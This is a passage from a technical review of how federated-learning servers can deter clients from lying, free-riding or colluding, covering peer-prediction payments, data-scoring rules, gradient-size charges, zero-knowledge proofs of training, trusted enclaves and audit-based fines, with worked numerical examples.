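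The defences can also penalise honest clients. When three, five or seven clients inflated one another's scores, the coordinator caught all of them but also flagged six or seven honest reports per round, roughly a third of the honest clients. Under the check on starting models, at the setting tested, a client replaces any "before" model less accurate than its own, so an honest neighbour whose model is slightly less accurate loses some credit.

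Comparing reports works only if each neighbourhood has an honest majority and honest neighbours give a client roughly the same score. With non-IID data, their scores may differ. A children's hospital's model might help a general hospital a great deal but add almost nothing for another children's hospital. The two receiving hospitals' honest reports would then disagree, and the coordinator could mistake the difference for a lie.

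## Can the server reward honesty without knowing the truth?

A server with no test data and no power to audit its clients can still base payments on how their messages compare. Researchers have studied two ways to do this. Under peer prediction, the server pays a client when its reports agree with other clients' reports more often than chance would explain. Under the other method, the server charges clients whose updates are unusually large or unusually far from the average, so that distorting an update costs a client more than it gains. Both methods require enough of the other clients to be honest.

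### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dorner and colleagues recount that peer prediction began as a way to get honest ratings from users of online platforms. Paying clients only for agreeing with each other would not work, because they could all give the same answer every time. Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), which Witt and colleagues proposed in May 2026, subtracts the agreement that comes from habits like this.

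In one version of KFCA, a client's report is the list of signs in its update, with a plus for each parameter it would raise and a minus for each it would lower. The server pairs up clients and picks some parameters at random as bonus parameters. For each one, it checks whether both clients sent the same sign. It then compares one client's sign for a second parameter with the other client's sign for a third. Those two signs concern different parameters, so they should match only by luck or habit. The payment is

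$$\mathbf{1}\{r_A^k = r_B^k\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_A^p = r_B^q\}$$

Here $r_A^k$ is client A's sign for the bonus parameter $k$, $p$ and $q$ are the other two parameters, and each bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The server averages the payment over all bonus parameters and several partners.

Suppose hospital A's signs for four bonus parameters are + − + −, and hospital B's are + − + +. They agree on three out of four. For the second comparison, the server draws one sign from two of A's other signs, + and −, and one from two of B's, − and +. These match half the time. Each hospital therefore earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

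| What the hospitals send | Agreement on the same parameter | Agreement on different parameters | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send their true signs | 75% | 50% | +0.25 |
| B flips all its signs | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| B sends only pluses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both send only pluses | 100% | 100% | 0 |

An older rule, Correlated Agreement, rewards any combination of answers that occurs more often than it would by chance. If hospital B flips every sign, "A plus, B minus" becomes such a combination, and B receives the same reward as if it had been honest. Witt and colleagues tested this with five clients, one of which flipped its signs. The shared model became less accurate, but Correlated Agreement still gave the attacker its full reward, while KFCA gave it less.

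KFCA works only if honest clients give the same answer more often than chance and different answers less often. With signs, this holds if each client's signs are right more often than wrong, where the right sign is the one that would improve the shared model. Suppose honest clients get a sign wrong with probability $\alpha$, and a share $\lambda$ of clients flip all their signs. If pluses and minuses are equally common, an honest client's expected payment is

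$$(1-2\lambda)\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right]$$

With an error rate of 20%, an honest client earns 0.18 if nobody lies and 0.07 if 30% of clients lie. If 60% lie, an honest client loses 0.04, because the liars agree with one another more often than the honest clients do.

### Tests with flipped, random and outdated updates

Witt and colleagues tested KFCA on language models that clients adapted for general text, finance, medicine and programming. Each client trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the main model stayed fixed.

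| Update sent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest | +0.21 to +0.45 |
| Honest for 75% of parameters, random for the rest | About half the honest reward |
| Honest for 50%, random for the rest | About a quarter of the honest reward |
| Honest for 25%, random for the rest | Close to zero |
| The client's own update from an earlier round | Less than the honest reward, and lower the older the update |
| All zeros, or random numbers | Zero in expectation |
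| Honest with every sign flipped | −0.37 to −0.46 |

The ranking matches the theory, but some of the amounts do not. By the formula, a client that is honest for 75% of parameters should earn 75% of the honest reward, but it earned half. A flipped update should lose exactly what the honest one would earn, but the smallest honest reward was 0.21 and the smallest loss from flipping was 0.37. Witt and colleagues do not explain these differences.

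The conditions also favoured the method, because the clients' data was IID and only two clients took part in each round. In a second application, five clients trained a model to spot missing components on circuit boards. KFCA gave the client with poor data a lower reward and the others similar rewards, but the dataset had only 672 images.

Witt and colleagues conclude that clients have no reason to cheat, since no dishonest update earned more than an honest one. But this leaves out the cost of training. Suppose an honest update scores 0.4, an outdated one scores 0.2, and training costs a client 3. If the server pays 10 per point, the honest client makes a profit of 1, while a client that skips training and resends an old update makes 2. At 20 per point, the profits are 5 and 4. The server therefore has to account for clients' training costs when it sets the rate, and clients may misreport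 those costs.

The sign-based payment also does not depend on the size of an update, so a client could multiply its whole update by 100, dominate the average, and still receive full payment.

### When clients copy the same signal

Clients earn nothing by sending only pluses, but they could coordinate on a pattern that does earn a reward. If they all repeated the shared model's last change, as some free riders do, they would agree on every bonus parameter but on only about half of the mismatched pairs. Each would earn about 0.5 without training, more than the honest clients earned in any of the tests. The model would keep moving in its old direction and learn nothing new.

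This is an inference from the payment formula. In their theory, Witt and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that clients cannot tell tasks apart and that their mistakes are independent conditional on the right answers. But parameters have fixed positions in the model, so clients can easily tell them apart.

A minority of clients could profit in a similar way. Suppose 40 of 100 clients send the same invented pattern, half pluses and half minuses, and two honest clients earn 0.21 when the server pairs them. With random pairing, each colluding client earns about 0.20 on average and each honest client about 0.13. Witt and colleagues prove that honesty pays better as long as fewer than half of clients collude, but their proof covers clients that flip or relabel their own signals, not clients that replace them with a shared invented pattern.

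Related research suggests these problems are not limited to KFCA. Dorner and colleagues cite a proof by Waggoner and Chen that peer prediction draws out what participants know in common, which may not be the truth. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty was a possible equilibrium, meaning that no rater could have gained by being dishonest if the others were honest.

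### Scoring the data itself

A server can also compare clients' data directly, if they are willing to hand it over. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, adapt a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The server sets aside one record from the other clients' data, with value $T$, and gives client $i$ the penalty

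$$L_i = \big(F_{Y_i}(T) - F_{Z_i}(T)\big)^2$$

Here $F_{Y_i}(T)$ is the share of the client's records with values of $T$ or less, and $F_{Z_i}(T)$ is the same share among the other clients' remaining records.

Suppose a hospital submits four patients aged 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the server sets aside a patient aged 50 from elsewhere. Half of the hospital's patients are 50 or younger, compared with 55% of the others' patients, so the penalty is 0.0025. If the hospital adds four invented patients aged 30, its share rises to 75% and the penalty to 0.04.

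That simple comparison does not always make honesty the best strategy. A small sample may be unusual by chance, so a client could add invented records to make it look more typical. In simulations with data like coin tosses, Clinton and colleagues found that three standard statistical comparisons each rewarded at least one kind of fabrication.

Their main rule avoids this if the server knows in advance how likely each possible population is. The server uses the client's records to make the best possible prediction of the other clients' share, then bases the penalty on the prediction's error. Since the server already makes the best use of the true records, changing them can only make the prediction worse on average. If everyone else is honest, the client does best by being honest too, and more genuine data lowers its expected penalty.

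A server rarely knows that much about medical images or text, so Clinton and colleagues also offer a version that does without it. The server may add some of the other clients' records to the client's own before comparing. If that gives $n$ records on the client's side and $m$ on the other, lying can reduce the expected penalty by at most

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 1,000 records on each side, the limit is 0.0005. The same expression is an upper limit on an honest client's expected penalty, so the guarantee means that this penalty is already too small for lying to reduce it by much. A small gain could still matter if the server based large payments on small differences in the penalty.

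For text and images, the server uses a neural network to turn each item into several hundred numbers, then averages the penalties across them. Clinton and colleagues had a client double its dataset by adding fakes from a generative model. The client's average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when it had 500 genuine questions about articles, and from 0.0002 to 0.0032 when it had 1,000 genuine pictures of flowers. The standard comparisons also caught these fakes. Both generators were small models, so the tests provide little evidence about fakes from stronger ones.

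KFCA needs only the signs of an update or a client's answers on a public dataset, whereas this rule needs the records themselves. So this rule suits a data marketplace better than hospitals that joined a federation to keep their records private. Hospitals could send the numbers from the neural network instead, but the server would have to trust them to calculate those numbers honestly.

### Effort and honest labels

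Peer prediction is useful in crowdsourced labelling, where checking every answer would defeat the purpose of hiring people to give them. KFCA builds on a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh designed for this setting in 2013. Dorner and colleagues describe another approach, by Cai and colleagues, which pays a worker more when a model trained on other workers' data predicts that worker's label well.

Such payments encourage effort only if other clients also make an effort. Under Witt and colleagues' assumptions, two clients' agreement beyond chance is proportional to the product of their effort rates. If one hospital labels 80% of its scans carefully and guesses the rest, and another labels 50% carefully, they earn 40% of the full reward. If the second hospital guesses every label, the first earns nothing however hard it works, so it is also an equilibrium for every hospital to guess.

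*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses peer comparison to pay clients for collecting data that makes their mix of labels more typical. If half of all scans should show pneumonia and 90% of a hospital's scans do, the hospital's distance from the target is 0.4 on the paper's measure. The server announces its payments before clients decide how much data to collect. The method still needs outside evidence, because the server must have validation data that matches the target.

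### Firms that benefit from their rivals' errors

Competing firms can distort what they send and then correct the shared result for themselves. In the simple version of Dorner and colleagues' game, $N$ firms estimate an average and can distort their reports by adding noise or a fixed error.

When a firm adds noise with variance $v$, it raises the squared error of each rival that relies fully on the shared result by $v/N^2$, but leaves its own error unchanged. So it can always gain by adding more. Firms can protect themselves by relying partly on their own data, but as long as they give the shared result any weight, their rivals have a reason to distort it. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which every firm's distortion is finite.

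The remedy resembles Hong and Duan's charge for privacy noise: a firm pays more the further its message $m_i$ lies from the average $\bar m$. The server then shares out what it collects:

$$p_i = C\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} C\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2$$

The payments always add up to zero. With ten firms, suppose one adds noise with a variance of 100. This raises each rival's squared error by 1, so the firm gains 1. At a rate of $C = 0.02$, it expects to pay 1.6, so the noise is not worth adding. In general, honesty by all is an equilibrium if

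$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

which is 0.0125 for ten firms. Each honest firm expects to pay nothing overall, because its charges and refunds balance on average. With ten firms, joining is better than working alone if a firm cares about its own error at least about 12% as much as about its rivals' errors. These results assume that firms can express the value of accuracy in money.

For models that train over many rounds, a high enough rate keeps each firm's noise below any chosen level, whatever the others do. This proof covers only noise that firms choose in advance, not distortions in a fixed direction or firms that adapt as training proceeds.

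Dorner and colleagues tested the payments on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, with three writers contributing in each round. A third of the writers could add noise, which increased their reward when there were no payments, but at a high enough payment rate they did best by adding almost none. Honest writers mostly faced small charges. At the highest rate shown, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 in total, while heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. Deterring noise required a higher rate on Twitter messages, where the corresponding figures were 0.034 and 0.079, so some honest clients paid noticeably more.

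Payments were still needed with robust aggregation. When the server used the median instead of the average, participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

### Clients that pull the model towards their own data

Clients can also have a reason to distort their updates even when they don't want to harm anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives an example with four clients and one parameter. The best values for the clients are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client's loss rises three times as steeply as the others' as the parameter moves away from its best value. If all four are honest, the parameter settles at 1.25. If the first client triples its gradients, the parameter settles at about 0.94, which lowers that client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third client's from 3.69 to 5.39.

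The solution in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* is to charge clients for the size of their updates:

$$p_i = C\left[\lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose three hospitals' updates each have a squared size of 4, so nobody pays. If one hospital triples its update, the squared size of that update becomes 36, so the hospital pays $32C$ and the other two receive $16C$ each. The paper proves that if the others are honest, a client's best strategy is close to honesty and it can gain only a little by lying. The proof requires a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not generally have.

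The experiments trained neural networks on handwritten characters, Twitter messages and lines from Shakespeare. One of three large clients exaggerated its gradients while the other two were honest. High enough payments made exaggeration unprofitable in all three tasks, although on the Twitter data it was barely profitable even without them. The payments also worked with median aggregation and federated averaging.

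The proof covers clients that enlarge their updates or add noise, but not clients that shrink them. If one of the three hospitals sent only zeros, it would receive $4C$ in that round, and the two that trained would pay $2C$ each. If all three sent zeros, nobody would pay, and the first to start training would be charged for it. The payment rule therefore needs a separate defence against free riding. Dorner and colleagues' rule is less vulnerable to this, because an all-zero update is usually some distance from the average.

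### Payments over a long training run

Small gains from lying can add up over thousands of rounds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, find that the two payment rules above don't guarantee a limit on a client's total gain if training continues indefinitely. They propose balanced payments that keep the total gain finite. Their system is related to federated learning but has no central server. Clients exchange model parameters with their neighbours and pay one another directly.

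The payment depends on how abruptly a client's model $\theta$ changes direction or speed:

$$D_t = \lVert \theta_{t+1} - 2\theta_t + \theta_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The neighbour with the larger $D_t$ pays the other $C_t$ times the difference between their two values. Suppose one client's parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3, and its neighbour's goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.7. Their values of $D_t$ are 0.01 and 0.09, so the neighbour pays $0.08C_t$. Both clients have all the numbers, so each can check the amount.

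As training continues, each client takes smaller steps and the payment rate increases. Chen and Wang prove that if a client's neighbours are honest, the distortion it would choose shrinks towards zero. With the settings from one of their experiments, the upper bound on that distortion falls to about 1% of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. The clients' models still approach the best shared solution, and honest clients' expected payments also approach zero. The guarantee holds for convex losses, which have no low points where training could get stuck short of the best solution.

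In experiments with five clients in a ring, two manipulated their gradients. Without payments, they gained by exaggerating the gradients or adding noise, and accuracy fell. High enough payments made honesty their best choice and reduced the damage to accuracy.

Chen and Wang acknowledge that demanding stricter honesty requires higher payments, which might deter some clients. They also exclude malicious clients from their analysis, although such clients could even receive money by always using very small gradients. They argue that an ordinary free rider would not want to do this, because its model would get worse. But their analysis leaves out the cost of training, so it does not settle whether saving that cost would make up for a worse model.

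### Competitors that lie together

The analyses of all three payment rules for updates test whether one client gains by lying alone. Dorner and colleagues expect their rule to withstand small groups of colluding firms but do not prove it. They warn that a large group could shift the average and so reduce its own penalties.

By their formula, even two firms can profit by colluding if the rate is low. In the earlier example of ten firms and a rate of 0.02, a single firm that adds 10 to its message gains 1 and pays 1.6. If two firms both add 10, they can tell each other and correct their own results. Their rivals' squared errors rise by 4, and each of the two gains about 3.6. Each pays only about 1.1, because the average has moved towards them. A rate above about 0.067 would deter the pair. If five firms did the same, they would be no further from the average than the honest firms, so their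 net payments would be zero at any rate.

### Honest clients that look dishonest

The payment rules differ in how they treat an honest client with unusual data. Suppose two general hospitals send an update of 1 for some parameter, and a children's hospital sends −1. The children's hospital pays about $1.33C$ under Dorner and colleagues' rule, because its update is far from the average. It pays nothing under the size-based rule, because all three updates are equally large. Size-based payments are therefore fairer to clients whose updates point in an unusual direction, but not to clients whose updates are unusually large.

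Under KFCA, a children's hospital whose signs were mostly the opposite of the others' would look like an attacker that flips its signs. Witt and colleagues argue that this should be rare, because all clients start from the same model and improve it on the same task. On MNIST with five clients and very uneven mixtures of digits, honest clients still earned a positive reward, but only 0.039, and on news articles with a milder imbalance they earned 0.150. If two clients have no categories in common, their expected reward is zero, the same as for random updates, even though each may have data that the model badly needs.

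Clinton and colleagues assume that all clients' records come from one distribution. In the earlier example with patients' ages, an honest children's hospital would have 100% of its patients under 50, compared with 55% elsewhere. Its penalty would be about 0.20, five times that of the hospital that invented four patients.

Dorner and colleagues recognise that large charges based on luck would be unfair, and that clients who expect to be unusual might not take part, so the server would lose their valuable data. They recommend using the payments only among firms and keeping the rate as low as possible, though a low rate makes collusion easier.

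### Collecting the payments

A client that owes money can refuse to pay or leave, unless it has signed a contract or paid a deposit. Witt and colleagues assume that payments are possible. They sketch a system in which a blockchain holds deposits and makes payments automatically, but leave open who would provide the rewards. Someone has to fund them because honest clients all expect to earn money under KFCA. The payments for updates need no outside funding. But in Chen and Wang's system, two neighbours that agree on the amount still have no central server to make the debtor pay.

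The server can reward honesty with data or accuracy instead of money. Clinton and colleagues describe a scheme that gives clients access to more of the others' data when their own submissions score well. Dorner and colleagues have the server return a noisier result to any firm whose message is far from the average. The noise doesn't hurt a firm that relies only on its own data, so such a firm could distort its messages without limit. Dorner and colleagues overlooked this in earlier versions of their paper and found it while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their corrected theorem applies only to firms that give the shared result at least some weight.

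## Can clients be made to prove what they report?

A client can prove some of what it reports. It can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a stated calculation on a fixed set of records, without revealing the records. Trusted hardware can give similar evidence much faster. Neither method can show that the records are real or what they cost to collect. An auditor can investigate both questions, but a server can rarely afford to audit every client, so its fines for the liars it catches must be large enough to deter the rest.

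| Report | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample count | Yes, but the records may be invented | Yes, but the records may be invented | Yes, by tracing records to their source |
| Local loss | Yes, on the records the client chose | Yes, on the records the client chose | Yes, by repeating the calculation |
| Training done | Yes, at very high cost | Yes, if the device has the hardware | Yes, if the client kept its data and logs |
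| Privacy noise added | Yes, for small models | Yes, if the device has the hardware | Yes, if the client kept its logs |
| Cost | No | No | Partly, from invoices and payrolls |

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The client first commits to its records by sending the server a short fingerprint derived from them. If it later changes a record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The client then writes the calculation as a long series of additions, multiplications and table lookups, and proves that it carried out each one correctly.

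The server can check a client's report without repeating the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique called the sumcheck protocol, which tests a long sum at random points. Suppose a hospital's losses on two scans are 5 and 7. It commits to the line $5 + 2x$, which equals 5 at $x = 0$ and 7 at $x = 1$. To claim a total of 9 instead of 12, it must present a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add to 9, such as $5 - x$. Two different lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point will almost certainly reveal the false total. At $x = 1{,}000$, for example, the false line gives −995 and the committed line gives 2,005.

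Longer sums take several rounds, each of which halves the number of terms, so a sum over a million records takes about 20 rounds. A full zero-knowledge protocol also hides the values that this simple version reveals.

### Proving that a loss is low

Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, propose that clients prove their loss is below a threshold without disclosing the loss itself, which could leak information about their data. The protocol has four steps:

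1. The server publishes the model, the threshold and a number that is valid only for that round.
2. Each client calculates the model's average loss on its own records.
3. If the loss is below the threshold, the client generates a proof tied to that model and round number, so it cannot reuse an old one.
4. The server checks the proofs and counts how many clients passed.

On MNIST, a client took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and generate a proof of 0.79 KiB, which the server checked in about 0.3 seconds. On motion data from smartphones, the client averaged about 0.12 seconds and the server about 0.1 seconds, with an average proof size of about 0.26 KiB. Commey and colleagues attribute the faster times largely to a simpler model. But the averages probably count missing proofs as zeros, because only a third of attempts on the motion data produced a proof, and the average proof size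 and checking time are almost exactly a third of the MNIST figures.

These times are of little use for estimating how long it would take to prove a loss. The proposed design covers the whole loss calculation, but Commey and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested only compares a number with the threshold. In that version, a hospital with a true loss of 2.0 could enter 0.3 and still produce a valid proof.

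Even under the full design, a hospital could calculate its loss on only its ten easiest scans, or on invented ones, because clients do not commit to their records. A pass or fail result is also not enough for methods such as FedLAW, which uses the losses themselves to set weights, or for checking how losses change from round to round.

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has clients prove a different measure of quality, which is how similar their models are to a benchmark model. The server trains the benchmark on its own clean data and sends it to every client. Each client calculates its similarity score, then sends the server the score, a proof of that score and a fingerprint of its model. The server asks only the highest-scoring clients to upload their models, and it can use the fingerprints to confirm that each client uploads the model whose score it proved.

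This score depends only on the two models, so the client cannot raise it by choosing easier records for the calculation. But a free rider could return a slightly altered copy of the benchmark and get an almost perfect score. Wang, Jin and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and rely on separate proofs of training to guarantee it.

### The cost of proving a training run

A proof of training has to cover every step, including all the intermediate values and the gradient calculation. AI chips are fast partly because they work with low-precision numbers, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system that proves the fine-tuning of language models, takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as the step itself takes.

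*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a time for an earlier system, Kaizen, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives times for a newer one. The table's last column multiplies each of these times by 10,000, assuming that the client proves steps one after another.

| System | What the client trains | Proving time per step | Proving time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | An image classifier | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
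| VeriLoRA | An adapter for a language model of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | 14 to 29 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | An adapter for a language model | 17 to 31 seconds | 2 to 4 days |

The models and hardware differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The two faster systems do less work because they keep the main model fixed and prove changes only to a small adapter. They still need data-centre graphics processors, which a hospital could rent but a phone could not use for every update. Memory is another limit. When Xia and colleagues proved one step for a 13-billion-parameter model with long inputs, the job did not fit in the 40 gigabytes on one of their processors, although it ran on an 80-gigabyte version.

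Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the final proof for a full run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in about 0.2 seconds.

In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a client sends its update immediately and generates the proof in the background, so proving doesn't delay training. By default, the other participants wait two epochs before challenging a client whose proof has failed, so a false update could influence the model in the meantime.

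Narrower proofs can require less computation. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, which proves that a client limited the size of each record's gradient and added the privacy noise it declared. This takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. With 1,000 records, one pass would take between about six minutes and two and a half hours. A server could use such a proof to check clients' claims about noise. Otherwise, it would have to accept those claims or try to influence them through payments.

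In Liang and colleagues' system, a developer proves a finished model's loss on test data instead of proving the training steps. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the data, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The estimated proving time, based on benchmarks of the main operations in the model, is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long training took.

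In federated learning, a server that receives a client's model could run the same test itself, so this proof would help mainly when the server cannot see the model. The proof would not show how the client obtained the model, so a client that copied a good one would pass.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor where the machine's owner cannot read or alter a running program. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its fingerprint. If a hospital trained inside an enclave, the server could confirm that an approved program had counted the records and calculated the loss and the update. Xia and colleagues describe enclaves as fast, but point out that everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's software.

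Enclaves need specific hardware, which Wang, Jin and colleagues count as a drawback compared with proofs. Many systems rely on Intel's SGX, a feature of some PC and server processors. Phones often have a secure area too, but manufacturers usually reserve it for small jobs such as storing keys, and cheap sensors may have none. Google's 2019 system uses remote attestation on phones, which is a weaker check than running the training in an enclave.

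Even where enclaves are available, they have weaknesses. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which the server combines updates inside an enclave, so that clients do not have to trust the server's operator. The operator still controls everything around the enclave, so it can block incoming messages or restart the enclave from an older saved state (a rollback).

Together, these powers can reveal an update that the enclave was meant to hide. Suppose three hospitals send 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and the enclave publishes the plain average, 0.6. The operator rolls the enclave back, blocks hospital B's message and runs the round again, which gives 0.7. It can then work out hospital B's update:

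$$3 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.4$$

The operator can also use blocking and rollback to choose which clients take part. In one experiment, Wu, Yang and colleagues excluded clients that held pictures of trucks, and the resulting model recognised trucks poorly. They found that all five existing designs they examined were vulnerable to biased selection and that four were also vulnerable to repeated aggregation. The fifth, a Google design, keeps a ledger that the operator can extend but not rewrite.

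DIST-FL divides the job among several servers, which keep a shared ledger and exchange records of which updates have arrived. It requires a majority of the servers to be honest. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested it on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, and it performed about as well as a single enclave. They do not address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip through clues such as timing.

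Their attacks come from the server's operator, but a client would have the same powers over an enclave on its own machine. A hospital could run the approved program several times with different selections of scans and send only the result that earned it the most, and every attestation would still be genuine. Wu, Yang and colleagues set client attacks aside because they think robust aggregation can "readily" neutralise them. That is too optimistic for false reports, because all four defences that Shi and colleagues tested lost accuracy against false sample counts.

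### Correct calculations on invented records

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans and wants credit for 1,000. It could make nine slightly altered copies of each scan, commit to all 1,000 images, train on them as instructed and prove that it did so. The proof would be valid, since the hospital trained on 1,000 committed images. A second proof could show that no two images are identical, but not that each one shows a different patient.

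The definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, has the same limit. A valid proof means that the client knows a dataset from which the stated procedure produces the model, but that dataset can come from anywhere. Wang, Jin and colleagues claim more when they write that commitments and proofs can ensure the "authenticity" of training data. A commitment keeps the data from changing, but a client can commit to invented data. A scanner that signed every image it took would make it harder to invent data, although a hospital could still scan the same patient repeatedly.

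Proofs also do not show whether the data is useful or what it cost. A thousand genuine scans may teach the model nothing new, and the proof would be equally valid whether each scan cost 1 or 4 to prepare. A proof of the sample count would supply a figure that FACT assumes the server has, but a hospital could reach the required count with invented scans at almost no cost.

### Audits and fines

An auditor can ask for evidence from outside the calculation, such as patient files, invoices and staff records. Commitments make audits more effective, because a hospital cannot replace its invented scans after learning that an auditor is coming. If 10% of a hospital's 1,000 committed scans are invented, an auditor who tries to trace 30 of them to patients has about a 96% chance of picking at least one invented scan. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which a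 developer commits to its data and model before auditors request calculations on them. The developer can answer without revealing the data or the model.

Such inspections are too expensive to carry out on every client, so the fine must be large enough to make up for the low chance of detection. Suppose the server audits one client in twenty, an audit exposes every lie, and a caught liar pays a fine $F$ but keeps its gain $G$. Lying is not profitable on average if $0.05F \ge G$, so the fine must be at least 20 times the gain. If the server could also take back the gain, 19 times would be enough.

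Real audits make mistakes, and a more general rule from Kim and colleagues accounts for them. Under this rule, the smallest effective fine is the gain from lying divided by the difference between a liar's chance of being fined and an honest client's. The table applies it to a server that audits 5% of clients.

| Liars that an audit exposes | Honest clients that an audit wrongly accuses | Smallest effective fine | Honest client's expected fine |
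|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 times the gain | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 40 times the gain | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 times the gain | 25% of the gain |

In the last case, an honest client can expect to lose a quarter of what a liar could gain, which might keep it from joining. A small hospital might also be unable to pay a fine of 50 times the gain, in which case the fine would not fully deter it from lying.

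Kim and colleagues recognise that a fine can be too low to deter harmful behaviour, or so high that clients also give up useful cooperation, such as sharing information that improves the model. They argue that the second threshold is at least as high as the first, but their proof does not establish this. Suppose a harmful lie gains a client 5 and leads to a fine 20% of the time, while useful cooperation gains 1 and leads to a mistaken fine 10% of the time. Deterring the lie takes a fine of at least 25, but clients would stop cooperating if the fine were above 10. No fine would then both deter the lie and preserve cooperation, so the server would need more accurate audits.

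The server must also decide which clients to audit. Kim and colleagues propose choosing them one at a time, always adding the client whose audit would most reduce the expected harm, given those already chosen. Suppose auditing hospital A would reduce the expected harm by 10, hospital B by 9 and hospital C by 6. A and B share a records department, so auditing both would reduce it by only 12, while auditing A and C would reduce it by 16. With two audits available, the server would choose A and then C.

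If each extra audit adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group of audits, this method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. The guarantee depends on good estimates of what each audit would achieve. Kim and colleagues did not use the method in their experiments. If clients could predict which of them would be audited, the rest would know they could lie safely, so a server would probably want to select some clients at random.

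### When scores and real benefits diverge

An audit can also check whether a better score reflects a better model. Kim and colleagues measure the difference with a Price of Gaming, the share of the model's benefit in use (which they call welfare) that is lost when some clients work only to raise the score:

$$\text{Price of Gaming} = \frac{W_{\text{honest}} - W_{\text{gaming}}}{W_{\text{honest}}}$$

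They tested this with 30 clients and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories. The public score covered only the first five categories, while the researchers defined the real benefit as accuracy on the last five. In the second run, 30% of clients discarded their images from the last five.

| Accuracy | All clients honest | 30% of clients gaming the score |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, first five categories | 86.8% | 97.2% |
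| Real benefit, last five categories | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| All ten categories | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The Price of Gaming was 4%, even though the public score rose by more than 10 points. These clients could have truthfully reported their updates and even the number of images they used. Whether they did harm depends on how benefit is defined. If all ten categories mattered equally, the model improved by about one point.

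Kim and colleagues then estimated the loss by checking the model on data from only some clients. When they audited 10% of clients, the estimates of the Price of Gaming typically varied by 2.2 percentage points, more than half the 4% loss in the main test. Auditing half the clients reduced the variation to 0.6 points. These audits measured the overall harm and did not try to identify the clients responsible. They also relied on the audited clients' data being genuine.

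A separate simulation tested fines. When 30% of clients gamed the score, the benefit fell from 0.95 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also fell, from 0.95 to 0.36, which a server would surely notice, although Kim and colleagues write that it still looked healthy. Making the fines five times as severe lowered the Price of Gaming only from 67% to 64%, with almost no effect on participation. The simulation provides little evidence about deterrence, because the clients that gamed the score followed a fixed strategy and could not stop.

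A server can also make the score harder to game by including more of the results that matter. When Kim and colleagues gave the last five clothing categories a 60% weight in the public score, gaming reduced accuracy on those categories by 2.9 points instead of 5.2. About half of that improvement came from lower accuracy in the honest run used for comparison, so the new score may have helped less than it appears.

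## Can one defence handle both liars and attackers?

No published scheme reliably handles both liars and attackers. The closest ones pay or score clients and also reject harmful updates. They work well against crude sabotage if the server has clean test data, but much less well against clients that skip training or attackers whose updates pass the test. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers decided beforehand which clients would cheat, though some real cases come from a few open networks that pay anonymous participants.

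### How payments and robust aggregation interfere

In principle, payments and robust aggregation rules complement each other. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model. Ten want to sabotage it, 60 would fake their work if they gained from it, and 30 are honest whatever happens. Without payments, 70 updates could be bad, too many for any rule that needs an honest majority. If payments kept the 60 selfish hospitals honest, only ten bad updates would remain, which a robust rule could probably contain.

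But payments influence only clients that respond to money. In the earlier auction, the server needed two of three hospitals, whose costs were 10, 14 and 20. If a saboteur joined and bid zero, it would displace the hospital with a cost of 14 and receive the threshold price of 14. The other hospitals would still do best by reporting their costs honestly, but the server would be paying a client that sabotages the model.

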